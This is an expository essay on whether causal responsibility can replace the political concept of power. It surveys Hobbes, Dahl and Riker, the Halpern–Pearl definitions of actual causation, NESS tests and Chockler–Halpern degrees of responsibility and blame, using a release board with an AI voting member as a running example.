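# Can causal responsibility replace the concept of power? Actual causation and degrees of responsibility for people and AI agents

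## Why would anyone replace power with causation?

In political science and philosophy, power is an agent's ability to affect outcomes or what other people do. Causal responsibility is the part an agent's action played in bringing about a particular event. Scholars have mostly studied the two separately. Political scientists ask who runs a city or controls a legislature, while lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists ask whose act caused a death, a fire or a system failure. But the two concepts are closely related. If a minister has the power to close a hospital, presumably the minister can cause it to close, and it is not obvious what the first description adds to the second.

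The suspicion that the concept of power adds nothing leads to the replacement thesis, which holds that measures of causation and responsibility can serve every purpose for which people use a separate concept of power. The thesis translates "agent i has power to x" as "i can cause outcome x", and "i has power over j" as "i can cause j to act in a way that j otherwise would not". For past power, "did cause" replaces "can cause". On this translation, ascribing power is a special case of ascribing causation, in which the cause is something an agent does or could do and the effect is a social event. For example, a merchant who can cause a famine by withholding grain has power, but a drought that can cause one does not, because it is not an agent. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, used the political theorist Matthew Braham's conceptual analysis of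 this idea to build a measure of how far each voter caused the result of a single vote.

Someone can accept the translation of power into causal terms and still keep the concept. A poison is a substance that causes illness or death, but we keep the word "poison" because it is useful. To replace the concept of power, one has to show that the causal vocabulary leaves nothing out.

### From Hobbes to Riker

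Thomas Hobbes held that power and cause are the same thing. Duncan traces this view through *De Corpore* (1655) in *Hobbes on Powers, Accidents, and Motions*. Hobbes defines a cause as a collection of "accidents", roughly properties, some in the thing that acts and some in the thing it acts on. The effect follows if and only if all of them are present. An agent has the power to produce the effect when it has all the properties needed on its own side. Those same properties make up what Hobbes calls the efficient cause, so an agent's power is the efficient cause. We call it a cause when the effect is in the past and a power when the effect is in the future: "Cause respects the Past, Power the Future time." In Hobbes's example, one body pushes a second, which pushes a third. The second body's motion is an effect if we look back to the first body and a power if we look ahead to the third.

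This identification implies that the only possible acts are the ones that actually happen, because Hobbes defines an act as impossible if the full set of properties it requires never comes together. A king who never dissolves parliament, for example, could never have dissolved it. Duncan finds this definition of the impossible confusing or tendentious, and hardly any student of politics would accept it. A modern defender of the thesis needs a better account of what "can" means in "can cause".

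In the 1950s the idea returned as a problem of measurement. Herbert Simon published a paper on the definition of the causal relation in 1952 and another on observing and measuring political power in 1953. According to *Herbert Simon's Causality*, his framework identified causal structure by intervening on one part of a system and seeing which relations stayed the same. March's *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence* (1955) drew on both papers and warned against inferring influence from correlation. March noted that the premiers of Hungary and Romania might behave alike without either influencing the other.

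Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, defined power in terms that sound causal, but he wrote that he would "quite deliberately" avoid the possible identity of power with cause, because he expected it to drag him into unsolved philosophical problems. He is often listed among those who equated the two, which is accurate only with that qualification. *The Concept of Power* (1957) proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its normal route does have power over the drivers. Dahl measured the amount of power as p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B responds if A does not. In one of his examples, a student has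 a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays if left alone and a 99 in 100 chance if threatened with failing the course, so the teacher has 0.98 of power over that piece of reading.

William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) compared five formal definitions of power, including those of March and Dahl, and found at least four distinct meanings. Power could rise under one definition while falling under another. For example, one defines power as the ability to control another person's rewards and another as the ability to control events, but in a larger group the ability to punish may lead the others to combine against the punisher. Riker traced the disagreement to two notions of cause. One treats a cause as a recipe for producing an effect, such as heating iron to make it glow. A recipe identifies something to manipulate and takes everything else for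 granted, as when we say that a monopolist raised the price by restricting supply and leave out the state of demand. The other treats a cause as a necessary and sufficient condition, with the aim of fully explaining why the outcome occurred. Riker argued that definitions of power over people tend to rest on recipes, and definitions of power over outcomes on full explanations. He himself defined power as "potential cause."

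This helps explain why some of these writers hoped to drop the word "power". Dahl reported the suspicion that a label with so many meanings in so many cultures names many things, and that the study of power is therefore a "bottomless swamp". Riker's first impulse was to banish the term altogether, but he expected little sympathy from colleagues and asked only that every definition of power state the theory of cause behind it. If causation could be made exact, researchers might ask their questions in causal terms and stop arguing over what power really is. But Riker himself traced the confusion about power to confusion about cause, so replacing one word with the other in 1964 would not have removed it. The proposal becomes more attractive with an exact language for causal claims, which came later, mainly from computer science.

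### A release board with three members

In a simple example, a software company has a release board vote on every new version of its product. The board's three members are two engineers, Ana and Ben, and an AI system that examines the code and votes. A version goes out if at least two members vote yes.

Asking whether the AI system has power here can mean at least three things. The first is whether it can affect the release. It can, because its vote decides the matter whenever Ana and Ben disagree. The second is whether it did affect the release at last Tuesday's meeting, which depends on how the others voted. The third is whether it affects releases through another agent. If Ben has stopped reading the code and simply copies the AI system's vote, the AI system has a second vote in practice, but a record of the meeting will show only that Ben voted yes. Dahl described a human version of this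 case, in which a corporation's president gets immediate compliance with each new policy, but the head of the sales department had suggested every one of those policies to him first.

People use "power" for all of these, which causes a good deal of confusion. Riker considered three participants who have equal chances to influence the outcome and no chance to influence one another. The board matches this case exactly as long as everyone votes independently. The Shapley–Shubik index, which was built for voting, gives each member a power of 1/3, because each is equally likely to cast the vote that completes a majority. Dahl's measure is zero for every pair of members. The two results are compatible because the Shapley–Shubik index measures influence over the release, while Dahl's measures influence over a colleague.

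Now for the exact language. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe a situation by a structural causal model, a set of variables together with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. For the board, let A, B and S stand for the votes of Ana, Ben and the AI system, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let R be 1 if the company releases the software and 0 if it does not. Whatever leads each member to vote one way or the other lies outside the model, in three background variables U_A, U_B and U_S. The equations are:

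A = U_A

B = U_B

S = U_S

R = 1 if A + B + S ≥ 2, and R = 0 otherwise.

A context is a setting of the background variables. Once we know the context, we can work out every other variable from the equations, provided that they contain no loops. Loops, in which a variable depends on itself by way of others, are common in politics. March mentions voters whose intentions affect which party's account of the economy they hear. That account affects how they see the economy, which affects their intentions. A modeler can usually remove such a loop by giving each variable a date, so that intentions in May affect perceptions in June, and those affect intentions in July.

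The equations also determine what would have happened if things had gone differently. To work this out, we use an intervention, which replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations as they are. Suppose Ana and the AI system vote yes and Ben votes no. The context is U_A = 1, U_B = 0, U_S = 1, so A + B + S = 2 and the company releases the software. To see what would have happened if the AI system had voted no, we replace S = U_S with S = 0. Ana's and Ben's votes do not depend on S, so they stay at 1 and 0. The sum falls to 1, R becomes 0, and the company holds the software back.

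The AI system's vote was therefore a but-for cause of the release: without that vote, and with everything else following its normal course, the release would not have occurred. The same is true of Ana's vote. Ben's no vote was not a cause of the release, because changing it to yes leaves R at 1.

If all three vote yes, no member's vote caused the release under the but-for test. If S is set to 0, two yes votes remain and the software is still released, and the same holds for Ana and Ben. Chockler and Halpern describe the same problem in a larger vote. When a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, no vote is a but-for cause, whereas every vote for the winner is one when the result is 6 to 5. Their remedy is the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation, which also counts dependence that appears when other variables are changed or held fixed.

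Modeling Ben as a copyist requires changing only one equation, from B = U_B to B = S. Suppose Ana votes no and the AI system votes yes. Ben copies the yes, and the software is released. Setting S to 0 changes Ben's vote to 0 as well, so R becomes 0. Setting B to 0 also stops the release, but it leaves the AI system's vote unchanged because S does not depend on B. Both votes are therefore but-for causes, and the model also shows which vote determined the other. Ana has the same right to vote as she did before Ben stopped reading, but her vote can no longer change the result because Ben and the AI system always form a majority.

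### Single meetings and long runs

So far the causal claims have been about one meeting. "The AI system's vote caused Tuesday's release" is a claim of particular causation. "The AI system's yes votes get software released" is a general claim about what tends to follow such votes, and it resembles Riker's recipes, which concern repeatable kinds of event. The two kinds of claim can diverge. Suppose that over many meetings Ana and Ben each vote yes half the time, independently of each other and of the AI system. When the AI system votes yes, the software is released unless both engineers vote no, so it is released in three cases out of four. When the AI system votes no, the software is released only if both engineers vote yes, which happens in one case out of four. Applying Dahl's subtraction to the release itself, rather than to a person's response, gives 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The AI system therefore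 makes a substantial difference in the long run, even though its vote is not a but-for cause of the release at a meeting where everybody votes yes.

Frequencies alone can also mislead about the long run. Suppose instead that all three members look at the same test report and vote yes exactly when the tests pass. Every yes from the AI system now goes with a release and every no with a refusal, so the subtraction gives 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible value. But changing only the AI system's vote would not change the outcome. If the tests pass, Ana and Ben carry the motion without it, and if the tests fail, its yes would be the only one. March's example of the two premiers has the same problem. Dahl protected his classroom example by assuming that nothing else relevant to the student's reading had changed. That assumption is sensible, but it is also causal, so he did not avoid causation as fully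 as he had hoped, and it is hard to see how anyone measuring power could.

That supports the replacement thesis, but it shows only that an account of power needs causation. To replace the concept of power, a causal measure would first have to identify who has power over an outcome. The but-for test fails to do this when the board is unanimous. The software was released because the members approved it, yet under the test nobody counts as having caused the release.

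A replacement for power should also let us compare how much influence each agent has, though the concept of power doesn't always let us do this either. Dahl asked whether he had more power than the New Haven police. He could bring ten students to a Friday examination, and the police could keep about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought the question had no answer unless one was prepared to treat the two relationships as comparable. We could reasonably leave that question unanswered under a replacement concept too, but we should be able to make comparisons within a single board, such as one that Felsenthal and Machover describe. If three voters all say yes, each seems more responsible for the result when the rule requires unanimity than when it requires a majority, because under unanimity each could have stopped it.

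The measure would also have to apply before and after the event. Someone deciding whether to give an AI system a seat on the board wants to know what it will be able to bring about or prevent, while an investigator later explaining a faulty release wants to know what the system did.

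## When does an action count as a cause of what happened?

The but-for test is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases, as Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), and it gives the right answer in simple cases. It fails in cases of what philosophers call overdetermination, where more causes were present than the outcome needed. In the 11–0 election, for example, no single vote was a but-for cause. This result may seem acceptable, since Chockler and Halpern remark that people do describe the cause of such a victory as "diffuse".

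A case that is harder to dismiss involves two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's passes through the place where the bottle stood. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Yet anyone who saw it would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. This is a case of preemption, in which one process causes the outcome and stops another that would have caused it.

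A definition of causation has to specify which changes to the rest of the situation we may imagine when we test an action. In the election, a single vote can count as a cause if we imagine that some of the other voters had voted differently, so that this vote decides the result. But if we may also imagine that Suzy did not throw, then whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw, and his throw counts as a cause too.

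### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed such a rule in 2001 and revised it in 2005 in the journal version of *Causes and Explanations*. Their idea is that an effect need not depend on its cause in the actual situation, but does depend on it under some contingency, meaning a setting of other variables.

To state the rule we need a little notation. Write (M, u) ⊨ φ when φ is true in the model M and the context u, and write [Y ← y]φ when φ would be true if we intervened to set Y to y. X can be one variable or several. In the 2001 version, X = x is an actual cause of the outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

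AC1. (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.

AC2. We can divide the variables inside the model into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find values x′ and w such that

(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, and

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the values those variables actually had.

AC3. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from the cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too. Part (a) of AC2 applies the but-for test under the contingency W = w. Part (b) limits the contingencies we may use. The variables in Z make up the process leading from the cause to the outcome. With the cause in place and W set to w, the outcome must still occur even if we return any of the variables in Z to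 their actual values.

For the election, let V₁ to V₁₁ be 1 for a vote for the winner and 0 for a vote against. The candidate needs at least six votes to win. To test V₁, put V₂ to V₆ in W and set them to 0, which makes the count 6–5. If V₁ also changes to 0, the candidate loses 5–6, so (a) holds. If V₁ stays at 1, the candidate wins, and returning V₇ to V₁₁ to their actual values makes no difference because they never changed, so (b) holds. The first vote is therefore a cause of the victory, and the same argument applies to the other ten. Under this definition, the AI system's vote on the unanimous release board is also a cause, because it decides the release if we suppose that Ben had voted no.

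The rocks need more care, because the answer depends on the model. A naive one has three variables: ST for "Suzy throws", BT for "Billy throws" and BS for "the bottle shatters", with BS = ST ∨ BT, where ∨ means "or". In this model the children play identical roles, and both throws are causes. That would be reasonable if the rocks hit at the same moment, but the model cannot distinguish that story from the one in which Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern and Pearl therefore added SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

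SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

| Setting | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw (what happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy throws, Billy does not | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws, Suzy does not | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Billy throws, Suzy does not, and we return BH to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test Suzy's throw, we put BT in W and set it to 0. If Suzy does not throw either, the bottle stays whole, which satisfies (a). If she throws, the bottle shatters, and returning SH to 1 or BH to 0 changes nothing because they already have those values. This satisfies (b), so her throw is a cause.

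Billy's throw fails the same test and is not a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle. Suppose we put ST in W and set it to 0. If Billy does not throw, the bottle stays whole, so (a) holds. If he throws, it shatters. But BH is part of the process that would lead from his throw to the broken bottle, and its actual value was 0. When we return it to 0, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so (b) fails. No other division of the variables works either.

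### The revisions of 2005 and 2015

The 2001 version allowed too many contingencies. Mark Hopkins and Pearl imagined a prisoner who dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own gun. The first man loads, the second does not fire, and the third shoots the prisoner dead. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death, because the death depends on the loading in the contingency where the second man fires and the third does not.

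The 2005 version strengthens part (b). The outcome must now occur when we make all of the changes in W and also when we make only some of them:

(bᵘ) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for all subsets W′ of W and Z′ of Z.

Suppose we make only the change that stops the third man. The second man still does not fire, so the prisoner lives even though the first gun is loaded, and the loading fails the test. The eleven votes still pass, because if fewer than five of the other voters switch sides, the candidate wins by a larger margin. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that, as a side effect of the revision, a cause in the 2005 version can consist of several events, whereas in the 2001 version it is always a single event.

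Further counterexamples followed, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, responded with a simpler rule. When we argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, we point to what actually happened: her rock hit it and his did not. Halpern therefore allows us to freeze other variables at their actual values but not to change them. AC2 shrinks to one clause:

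(aᵐ) For some set W of other variables, whose actual values are w*, and some x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ.

Part (b) is no longer needed, since leaving X and W at their actual values always gives the actual outcome. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we freeze BH at 0 and suppose that she does not throw. Then neither rock hits, and the bottle stays whole. Freezing variables cannot show that Billy's throw is a cause, because SH was 1, and as long as it is 1 the bottle shatters whatever he does. The new rule also makes causes easier to compute. In Suzy's case, though, it relies on the odd supposition that Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern had already considered excluding such settings as unreasonable.

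The verdict on the election changes more, because we may no longer suppose that five other voters had switched sides when they did not. If we hold any of the other votes at 1 and change V₁ to 0, the candidate still wins 10–1, so no single vote is a cause of the victory. But if we change six votes together, the candidate loses 5–6, and changing only five of those six is not enough. Any six votes together are therefore a cause, and there are 462 ways to choose them. Halpern calls each vote in such a set part of a cause, and suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense.

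The 2015 version implies, a little awkwardly, that no single vote caused the victory but 462 combinations of votes did. However, it distinguishes cases that the earlier versions don't. If three voters all say yes, each vote is a cause by itself under a rule of unanimity, whereas under majority rule a cause consists of two votes together. Felsenthal and Machover wanted a measure of responsibility to reflect this difference. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each vote is a cause under both rules, so a separate measure of degree is needed to distinguish them.

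The 2015 version also gives a better result when a candidate is added. Suppose that A beats B by 17 votes to 2. No version counts B's two voters as causes of A's victory. But if we add a candidate C, who gets no votes, the 2001 and 2005 versions do count them as causes. If eight of A's supporters had switched to C, the count would be 9–2–8, and one of B's voters could then force a tie by moving to C. Halpern, who took the example from Jonathan Livengood, rules this out by not allowing the eight to switch. Under the 2015 version, any eight votes for A are together a cause of the win, and B's votes are not part of the cause.

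All three versions count every but-for cause as a cause. Halpern proved that anything that is part of a cause in the 2015 version is a cause in both earlier ones. The converse is false, so the 2015 version is the strictest.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The main rival to the but-for test is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It counts an action as a cause if the action belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that action. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the test from an idea that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated in 1959. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) illustrates it with three walkers who together lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger, when two could have done it. No walker is a but-for cause of the rescue, but each counts as a cause under the NESS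 test because any two walkers are enough and one alone is not. Likewise, in the 11–0 election, any six votes are enough and any five are not, so every vote counts as a cause.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a weak and a strong form of the test. In the weak form, an event c is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and that together suffice for the outcome, but would not suffice without c. The strong form also requires every other member of the set to be necessary. The weak form would let us include a child picking up twigs in a set with two of the lifters, and the strong form would not, but neither makes the child a cause. The two forms agree on which events are causes, because we can remove the unnecessary members of a set until only necessary ones remain, and c is never removed. The difference matters when someone counts the sets to measure how much each person contributed,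 and Braham and van Hees prefer the weak form for that purpose.

The test has met the most resistance over cases of preemption. Suppose that Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answered that the sufficient set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern found this unhelpful because, once Pamela has drunk the poison, either she is alive when it takes effect and it kills her, or she is already dead. She ends up dead in both cases, so the poisoning and drinking are sufficient without the extra condition, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. Halpern complained that the test did not define "sufficient", as it needed to.

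Beckers (2021), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, formalized the NESS test by treating structural equations as Wright's causal laws. A set of values is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whatever values the other variables take. C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if it is sufficient together with some other actual values, W = w, that are not sufficient alone. C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from C = c to E = e.

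The requirement of a chain rules out Billy's throw as a cause. Suzy's throw is sufficient for SH = 1, and SH = 1 is sufficient for the bottle to shatter, so her chain is complete. Billy's throw could affect the bottle only through BH. But BH was 0 because his rock did not hit, and throwing a rock never helps make BH = 0, so his chain breaks at the first link. Claire's poison is ruled out in the same way once the model has a variable for whether the poison took effect.

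Still, the plain NESS test has a strange result if Suzy stays at home. Her not throwing means that her rock does not hit, which lets Billy's rock hit, which breaks the bottle. Each link passes the test, so Suzy's not throwing is a NESS cause of the breakage, although throwing would have broken the bottle too. Beckers calls this unacceptable and adds a counterfactual condition. For C = c to count as a cause of an effect it produces along some path of variables, at least one other value of C must not produce the effect along that path or any part of it. When Suzy throws, the path runs only through SH (whether her rock hits). Not throwing would have produced the effect only along a path that also includes BH (whether Billy's rock hits), so her throw is a cause. When she stays at home, the path runs through both SH and BH. Throwing would have produced the same effect through SH alone, which is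 part of that path, so her staying at home is not a cause.

On Beckers's definition, each of the eleven votes is a cause in its own right. Sets of six matter both here and in Halpern's 2015 version, but this is partly a coincidence, because six votes are enough to win and six would also have to change for the candidate to lose. If one yes vote out of eleven were enough to carry a motion, each yes vote in a unanimous decision would be sufficient alone, but under Halpern's version only all eleven together would be a cause. It is reasonable to ask both what was enough to bring the outcome about, which the NESS test identifies, and what would have had to be different to prevent it, which Halpern's rule identifies.

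### The choice of variables

All these definitions let the modeler change the verdict by changing the model, which is an obvious objection to them. Billy's throw, for example, is a cause in the model with three variables but not in the model with five. Halpern accepts this and regards it as an advantage, because the argument is then about which model better represents the world. Lawyers already argue this way. To show that A's bullet rather than B's killed the victim, they produce evidence that the fatal bullet entered from the left, which adds a variable whose value depends on whose shot was fatal. Halpern warns against giving the bottle separate values for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock". Doing so gives the right verdict, but only because the modeler has already put the answer into the variable.

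The reply is convincing when evidence can settle which variables belong in the model, but less so for some of Halpern's other examples. In one, lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. In the simplest model, under the 2015 version, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. A second model adds a variable for "match and no lightning", and the fire starts if there is lightning or if this variable is 1. Holding the new variable at its actual value, 0, makes the fire depend on the lightning. The lightning is then a cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of any cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that a modeler who includes such a variable cares only about whether the fire was due to lightning.

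The same technique works for the release board. Suppose that all three members vote yes and that the minutes record who made up the majority: Ana and Ben only, Ana and the AI system only, Ben and the AI system only, or all three. We give each possibility its own variable, and the company releases the software if any of them is 1. If we freeze the first three at 0 and change the AI system's vote to no, the fourth becomes 0 and the release does not happen. The AI system's vote is now a cause by itself, whereas before it was only part of one. The same votes lead to the same releases in both models, so we could not use a record of votes and releases to choose between them. The choice depends on what the investigator wants to know, which may differ between the parties to an inquiry.

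### Normality and defaults

The equations alone also cannot settle some cases. An assassin changes his mind and doesn't poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Few people would say that the antidote saved the victim. But the equations have the same form as those for the forest fire. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match, and in both stories both conditions hold. As Halpern points out, any definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the antidote exactly as it treats the match. The 2001 and 2005 versions make the antidote a cause, while the 2015 version makes it part of a cause, along with the absence of poison.

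Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock therefore added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A contingency can reveal a cause only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. People do not typically put poison in coffee, so the situation with poison and no antidote is less normal than what happened, and the antidote is not a cause. The ranking also helps identify which omissions are causes. If a hospital has a hundred doctors and none of them treats a patient, we blame the doctor assigned to that patient. A situation in which that doctor treats the patient is more normal than what happened, but one in which an unassigned colleague does so is not.

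This gives the modeler still more freedom. Halpern concedes that a modeler could make any causal claim false by ranking the actual situation high enough. He answers that research on how people judge causes, together with the law, limits what counts as normal. Normal here covers what happens often, what morality requires, and what people have agreed to do. For instance, a seat belt that falls below the legal standard can be a cause of a death in a crash, but if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, we would blame the circumstances of the accident. This constraint is sensible, but it means a verdict about causes may already contain a judgment about who behaved properly. Anyone who wants to measure power without settling such questions first should probably leave the ranking out.

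### Whether one definition is enough

No definition of actual causation is generally accepted. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. New proposals keep appearing. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) returns to something close to the but-for test in a logic of actions, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on Halpern's 2015 definition.

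The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published seven definitions of actual causation between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them into three competing types. Under a counterfactual definition, we suppose that the cause had not occurred and check whether the effect would also not have occurred. Under a factual definition, we leave open whether either occurred, then suppose the cause and check whether the effect follows. Under a regularity definition, the cause must belong to a minimal set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the effect given the laws. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) proves that their latest definition, which they present as factual, is equivalent to one of their regularity definitions and also to a counterfactual one, so at least some of the disagreement between the types is about wording.

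Andreas and Günther defend their definitions by appeal to intuitive verdicts, but Beckers shows that they changed their minds about why some of those verdicts hold. Suppose that a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee does not. A trainee surgeon then saves the victim while another supervisor stands ready to operate. The two stories have the same structure, and the trainee seems to have caused the outcome in both. But under the three most recent definitions, the shot is a cause and the operation is not, because these definitions include a condition about which behavior departs from the norm. Beckers concludes that intuitions cannot serve as fixed data when their own defenders revise them, and he would rather build a definition on general principles.

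The definitions disagree mainly about backups, switches and idle precautions. All three Halpern–Pearl versions and Beckers's 2021 definition count every but-for cause as a cause, and in the five-variable model they all count Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's. Halpern showed in 2008 that a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples.

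In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) tried to isolate the core of the 2015 version. On their definition, A is a cause of B if (1) both are true, (2) there is some other truth C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true, and (3) no statement weaker than A meets the first two conditions. For Suzy's throw, C is "Billy's rock does not hit the bottle". This definition needs only a way of deciding what would have been true in other circumstances, not structural equations, so it can handle causes that the 2015 version cannot express, such as a person's beliefs or an either–or statement. If C is restricted to a list of variables' actual values, the two definitions agree in causal models. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) also restates Halpern's definition without interventions.

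Even without equations, the modeler still makes choices that affect what counts as a cause. If C can be any either–or statement, everything true becomes a cause of B. The verdict also depends on which alternative situations we treat as closest to the actual one. If neither child throws in the closest situation where Billy doesn't, then Billy's throw is a cause after all, unless we hold the background conditions fixed.

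Another example from Halpern and Pass bears directly on power. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and it explodes. Under the older definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion because he could have entered a code that would have prevented it. Under the new one, if C cannot be an either-or statement, the answer depends on which code he would have entered had he stayed, so running away was a cause if he knew the right code but not if he didn't. The new verdict seems better, but Halpern and Pass think the older one is arguably right when the code has only one digit. The difficulty is in deciding what Bob could have done, and a theory that translates power into "can cause" faces the same difficulty.

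Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a single definition. Pearl's early work distinguished actual causes from contributory causes. Halpern observes that the 2001 and 2005 versions lost this distinction and that his own contrast between a cause and part of a cause partly restores it. Keeping more than one concept seems reasonable for a committee. Someone explaining how a motion passed may want to know which votes helped make up a sufficient majority, while someone who wanted to stop it needs to know which votes would have had to change. But "can cause" then has more than one meaning, and anyone who uses it to replace "has power" needs to say which one they mean, much as Riker asked of definitions of power in 1964.

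## How responsible is each agent for the outcome?

The definitions of actual causation determine only whether something caused an outcome. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, each vote for the winner is a cause of the victory whether the count is 6–5 or 11–0, although a voter seems more responsible for the 6–5 result. Chockler and Halpern quantified this difference by asking how much of the actual situation would have to change before the outcome depended on a given action.

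### Counting the changes

An action that is not a cause of an outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0 for it. If it is a cause, the degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change to reach a contingency that passes the 2001 test. Freezing a variable at its actual value does not count as a change.

In a 6–5 vote, changing any one winning vote would change the result, so k = 0 and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. The five voters on the losing side have degree 0. At 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any single vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0, 500 must switch, and the degree falls to 1/501. On the release board, the AI system's yes vote has degree 1 if the count is 2–1 and 1/2 if it is 3–0. If the rule required unanimity, its vote would have degree 1 at 3–0, because a single no would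 stop the release. The measure therefore distinguishes the two voting rules, which the 2001 definition alone did not.

These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. They total 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 one, so nobody could use them unadjusted to divide a bill. Suppose that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment. If either rock was enough to shatter it, each thrower has degree 1/2, which would suggest charging them $50 each. If it took both rocks, each has degree 1, but Ned has still lost only $100. American tort law does not follow these degrees even when either rock was enough. As Chockler and Halpern note, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because there was another, and if Billy is broke, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

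When Suzy's rock arrives first, her degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies we allow. If we can hold BH (whether Billy's rock hits) at its actual value of 0, as in the 2015 version, the outcome depends on her throw without any change to what happened, so her degree is 1. If we exclude that contingency because Billy's accurate throw misses in it, we have to suppose instead that Billy doesn't throw, and that one change lowers her degree to 1/2. Billy's degree is 0 either way. A degree of 1 fits the view that Suzy alone broke the bottle, while 1/2 reflects Billy's backup throw. Someone who wants to know what Suzy could have prevented might think even 1/2 is too high, since the bottle would have broken whatever she did.

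Chockler and Halpern had doubts about the measure and suggested that "degree of criticality" might be a better name. A voter who wins an election 1–0 and a voter on the winning side at 100–99 both have degree 1, though the second can fairly object that 99 others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern also describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a degree of 1/2 and propose weighting the variables so that the larger load counts for more. The 1/2 seems to be a mistake. Removing either load would have kept the porch standing, so by their definition each person has degree 1, and weights make no difference when nothing else has to change. The proposal does work for a porch that collapses under 100 pounds, where either load is enough by itself. The unweighted degrees are then 1/2 each,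 and the weighted ones are 0.9 and 0.1. Halpern later considered letting the degree fall faster, as 1/2ᵏ, or counting how many different changes would make an action critical, and thought that different applications might need different versions.

### Blame and what the agent believed

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. An agent about to act usually does not know them, so Chockler and Halpern defined the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should expect. If Pr(M, u) is the probability, before the action, that model M and context u describe the world, and dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility the action would have there, then

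degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u),

where the sum runs over all the situations that the agent considers possible.

Suppose that ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held a live bullet and nine held blanks, and none of the marksmen knew which was which. The man with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Blame depends on what a marksman believed, so he would have responsibility 1 and blame 0 if he fired the live bullet while certain that it was a blank, and the reverse if he fired a blank while certain that it was the live bullet.

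Suzy's case shows the averaging. Before she throws, she considers four situations equally likely:

- Billy has already shattered the bottle, so her degree of responsibility would be 0.
- Billy throws extra hard and the rocks hit together, which gives 1/2.
- Her rock hits first, which gives 1.
- Billy does not throw, which also gives 1.

Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. If we exclude the contingency in which Billy's accurate throw misses, the third figure and her degree of blame both drop to 1/2.

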